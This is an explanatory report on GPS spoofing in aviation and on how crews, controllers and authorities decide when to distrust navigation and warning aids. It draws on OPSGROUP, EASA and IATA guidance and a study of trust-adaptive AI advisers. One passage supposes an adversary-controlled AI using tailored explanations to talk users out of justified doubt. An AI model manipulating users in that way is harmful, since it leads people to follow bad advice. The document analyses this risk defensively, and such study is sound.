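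Authentication proves who sent a message but doesn't show that the message is true. Airliners broadcast their position to controllers and other aircraft, usually as calculated by their own satellite receiver. If spoofing has caused that receiver to calculate a false position, the aircraft broadcasts it, and a signature would only prove that the aircraft sent it. Authentication would not have helped much at Natanz either, because the worm controlled the computers that sent the readings.

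Authentication removes only part of q, the probability in the earlier formula that an adversary controls the output. Suppose q is 10%, made up of an 8% chance that someone is forging messages in transit and a 2% chance that someone controls the sender. If signatures stop all forgery in transit, q falls to 2%. For the example aid and an adversary who always raises the alarm, the probability of a threat after an alarm then rises from 25% to 41%. An operator who took a valid signature as proof that the message was sound would put it at 49%, the figure for an intact aid.

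A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's IFF may be broken, as the Tornado's was.

### Switching off one warning and keeping another

When a check raises doubts about an aid, the operator needs an option between using it fully and switching it off. Patriot's standby setting blocked every launch, but the terrain-warning switch in many airliners inhibits only the look-ahead warning and leaves the basic one on. A crew can therefore discount one part of the system heavily and keep trusting the other.

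OPSGROUP's guidance, which its members based on the experience of crews and advice from manufacturers, divides the flight into stages:

| Stage | Look-ahead terrain warning | GPS |
|---|---|---|
| From 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before the spoofed area | Inhibit at cruise height if the airline's procedures allow | Disconnect from the flight management computer |
| Inside the area | Keep inhibited at cruise height | Navigate by beacons and inertial systems |
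| After leaving, once readings have been normal for about 10 minutes | Restore, and reset the computer if procedures allow | Reconnect, and reset the receiver if necessary |
| Approach | Expect false alerts and respond as the crew agreed beforehand | Avoid approaches that need it unless all systems are certainly working |

Crews on approach should follow the basic warning immediately, whatever happened earlier. The rule still makes sense if an attacker imitates this warning, as in Smith and colleagues' experiment, because obeying one false warning does little harm.

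Crews may forget to restore the look-ahead warning, which they switched off well before the part of the flight where it is most useful. OPSGROUP tells them to set a reminder to reverse their changes, and to tie it to a waypoint or coordinates because spoofing may have changed the aircraft's clock. Before restoring the settings, they should check that the time and date are correct, that the position and altitude are consistent, and that the ground speed fits the airspeed.

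A GPS receiver that has worked normally for ten minutes may still be corrupted, because false orbital data can cause errors much later. OPSGROUP therefore advises crews to trust it for some tasks but not others. A crew can reconnect GPS in cruise, where an error of a mile matters little and a controller may notice it, but should still avoid using it to descend between hills. When asking for another type of approach, the crew should also tell the controller about the earlier interference, so that the controller watches the aircraft more closely. After landing, an entry in the technical log should prompt engineers to do a full reset of the receiver, which could otherwise still be corrupted when the next crew uses it.

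If the crew agree on these rules before the flight, they don't have to estimate q while an alarm is sounding. Fixed rules still leave gaps. For example, OPSGROUP tells crews to plan for look-ahead alerts that repeat on a second approach, but leaves them and their airline to decide what the plan should be. A repeated alert in cloud among mountains is the hardest case, because the alert may be false but the basic warning cannot detect a cliff ahead.

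A check from the ground could help in that case. IATA recommends that air traffic control providers maintain a system that compares each aircraft's pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. Pressure altitude does not come from GPS, but the system also needs the aircraft's position, so it is fully independent of GPS only if that position comes from radar and not from the aircraft's own broadcasts.

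### Obey the first warning, then switch it off?

In *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots* (Quemener, 2024), an unnamed manager at a European airline describes a different rule. Crews at that airline perform the emergency manoeuvre at the first terrain warning, even if they can see it is false, and then analyse what happened. If the warning sounds again and the analysis has found no danger, they switch it off, knowing that other systems remain active.

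Neither EASA nor Airbus confirms this as a general rule. EASA's bulletin leaves the handling of suspected spoofing to manufacturers' instructions and does not specify when crews may inhibit a terrain warning. Airbus outlines a procedure in which crews consider "undue" terrain warnings within the interference area and restore systems afterwards. It describes the cockpit effects in documents for each aircraft type. The rule is therefore best regarded as one airline's practice in early 2024. It also conflicts with OPSGROUP's guidance, which lets crews inhibit the look-ahead warning before any false alert if their airline approves.

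Obeying the warning once is a good rule near the ground, where the warning may be true and a climb does little harm. It makes less sense at 35,000 feet. EASA reported in 2024 that pilots who reacted to false warnings had made fast climbs without coordinating with controllers. An adversary who knew the rule could also cause two false alarms where there was no danger, so that the crew would have switched the warning off by the time it mattered. The analysis between the alarms only partly guards against this, because finding no danger at one place doesn't show that the warning will be unnecessary an hour later. The rule would be safer if crews switched off only the look-ahead part and restored it before descent.

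EASA's 2026 bulletin makes obeying a doubtful alarm less dangerous. It introduces the phrase "GNSS pull up", which a pilot can use to tell the controller that the aircraft is climbing because of a terrain alert linked to interference with satellite navigation (GNSS), which includes GPS. The controller can then warn nearby aircraft of the climb so they can keep clear. The crew can act without first deciding whether the alarm is true. In the earlier example, a miss was three times as bad as a false alarm, so acting made sense above a 25% chance of a threat. If the radio call halved the harm from a needless climb, the threshold would fall to 14%, but the call takes time to work.

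### Displays and maps that show when to be suspicious

According to EASA, no cockpit alert tells a crew whether they are experiencing jamming or spoofing. They have to infer it from other displays, and the most useful ones show the raw sources separately. On many aircraft, the navigation display can show the GPS position, the inertial position and the flight computer's combined position as different symbols, so the crew may see one moving away from the others, which a single combined position would hide.

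A display of confidence is less dependable. Flight computers estimate the uncertainty of the aircraft's position, and a rapid rise in that estimate is a common sign of spoofing. But if the receiver detects no inconsistency in the false signal, the estimate may stay low and mislead the crew, like the false cues in Lebiere and colleagues' simulation. A confidence figure protects against deception only if its calculation uses some data that the adversary cannot change.

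Interference maps give crews some basis for estimating q before anything goes wrong. EASA supports tablet applications that show recent interference along the route, if airlines obtain the necessary approval. It also publishes a list of affected regions, which on 25 November 2026 included 43 regions for the previous week, six of them marked for spoofing (EASA, 2026). An algorithm identifies probable jamming where several aircraft that had been broadcasting good positions begin to report poor accuracy, and possible spoofing where aircraft seem to move at physically impossible speeds.

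The speed test catches a position that jumps across a country but could miss one that drifts slowly, so a region without a spoofing mark may still be unsafe. The maps are also slightly out of date when they reach the cockpit. They are still better than the vague warning the Munich pilots heard, because they give pilots a reason to suspect one aid in one place.

### Practice with false and true alarms

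EASA recommends that airlines include jamming and spoofing in regular training, and IATA suggests that they consider simulator sessions. The experiments with briefed seafarers and with people who had seen a diagnostic aid fail support such training. But the diagnostic aid failed without any adversary, so its users learned to look for mistakes but not for attempts to hide them.

Simulator sessions should mix genuine terrain warnings with false ones, and trainers should measure both how often pilots ignore genuine warnings and how often they act on false ones. If every warning in a session is false, pilots can score perfectly by ignoring all of them, and may leave mistrusting cockpit systems. An FAA guide lists such mistrust, along with delayed responses to alerts, among the possible effects of interference, according to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*.

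The signs crews practise with should also be specific. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists time shifts, disagreement between positions and false terrain warnings. OPSGROUP adds a change in the GPS date, especially a jump forward, which suggests the receiver may not recover properly after the spoofing ends.

### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

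AI advisers can change how they present advice when a user seems too trusting or too sceptical. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with science questions for laypeople and diagnoses for doctors. Each participant answered 30 questions. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI made random errors and was right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in an overconfident one.

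Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. When doctors disagreed with the AI and their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

Srinivasan and Thomason then changed the AI's behaviour at these extremes. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added an explanation that supported its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. They measured "inappropriate reliance" by adding the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of correct advice that they rejected:

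| Change | When it applied | Inappropriate reliance at those times | Accuracy at those times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Low trust | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Reasons for doubt | High trust | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |
| Ten-second pause after the advice | High trust | Improved | Improved |
| Ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice | Low trust | No clear benefit | No improvement |

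The figures cover only cases where the participant and the AI had initially disagreed, and the gains were smaller across all levels of trust. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. Supporting explanations and reasons for doubt both helped less when the AI showed them with every answer, and constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. The system depended on people reporting their trust, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate it well enough from behaviour alone.

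The experiment had no adversary. If there were one, showing a supporting explanation when the user's trust is low could be dangerous. This change makes sense when the user's doubt is probably mistaken, but if an adversary controls the AI, the doubt is correct and the explanation helps the adversary talk the user out of it, perhaps with altered explanations like Li and Yin's. Pauses and reasons for doubt are safer against an adversary who wants people to follow bad advice, though one who wants them to reject good advice could misuse the reasons for doubt.

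A separate program that the adversary does not control could decide when to add a pause or an explanation. It could also prompt a suspicious user to check an independent source instead of arguing for the AI's answer. Neither arrangement has the original version's experimental support. Even a good pause would be unsuitable for tasks such as responding to a terrain alarm, when a crew cannot spare the ten seconds that a doctor usually can before accepting a diagnosis.

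### Who may declare an aid suspect?

One crew's suspicion can protect other crews only if someone passes it on. Under EASA's bulletin, a pilot who notices interference reports it to the controller, who can then announce that satellite navigation is "reported unreliable" and give the area, the range of altitudes and the suspected cause. From the word "reported", other crews can tell that the information came from an aircraft. Because the announcement covers only satellite navigation, it gives them no reason to distrust their other instruments.

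A single pilot's report of interference may only mean that the aircraft's receiver is faulty. Several reports from the same area are much stronger evidence, and Franklin notes that reports help authorities identify where interference is occurring. IATA recommends that air traffic control computers also monitor the quality figures that aircraft broadcast. When these become much worse, the computer should alert the controller, who can advise the affected crews to use conventional navigation until the signal recovers.

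The volume of reports has become a burden. EASA's guidance now lets airlines stop reporting jamming to the authorities if it had no effect on safety, because automatic data show jamming more completely than reports do. The guidance still calls for a report of every spoofing event. The distinction is reasonable, but crews must tell jamming from spoofing without a cockpit alert that does so.

Withdrawing a declaration is harder than making one. A false alarm or a jumping clock gives crews something to report, but there is no comparable sign that an attack has ended. EASA's phrases allow controllers to give an end time for a planned outage or to say "until further notice". An automatic end time keeps people from distrusting a sound aid for months after they have forgotten the reason, but an attacker can wait until that time has passed.

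Suppose staff think there is a 50% chance that an intruder controls an aid. If an intruder would tamper noticeably in one case out of 20, then 20 cases without noticeable tampering reduce the probability to 26%. But if an intruder would stop tampering in response to the declaration, the probability stays at 50%. Staff should therefore withdraw a declaration because they have reset the aid, removed the intruder or compared the aid's output with a secure source, not just because a quiet period has passed. A quiet period is better evidence when the interference comes from a distant military transmitter that operates regardless of what airline crews do.

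An adversary can also exploit declarations that an aid is suspect. A forged announcement could make crews give up working satellite navigation, and neither voice radio nor today's text messages would prevent the forgery. An adversary might also cause a few conspicuous errors to persuade staff to make a genuine announcement. But if declarations require strong proof, an attack may be over before anyone can warn others. A distant authority can also be slow, as the Air Force's control over Patriot showed in 2003.

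Giving front-line staff and senior authorities different powers could limit both risks. A crew or controller could declare one aid suspect in a small area for a short time, without proof. A wider or longer declaration would require evidence from an independent channel and approval from someone more senior, and staff would confirm the declaration through a second line of communication before acting on it. A false report would then create extra work for only a few crews, and an adversary would need to corrupt more than one source to do greater damage. No experiment has tested this arrangement against people who try to exploit it.

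It would also depend on honest authorities. A state whose military sends false signals may also control the official notices to pilots, and has a reason to keep secret where or when it is spoofing. OPSGROUP tells crews to consult independent maps and listen to other pilots on the radio rather than rely on official notices alone.
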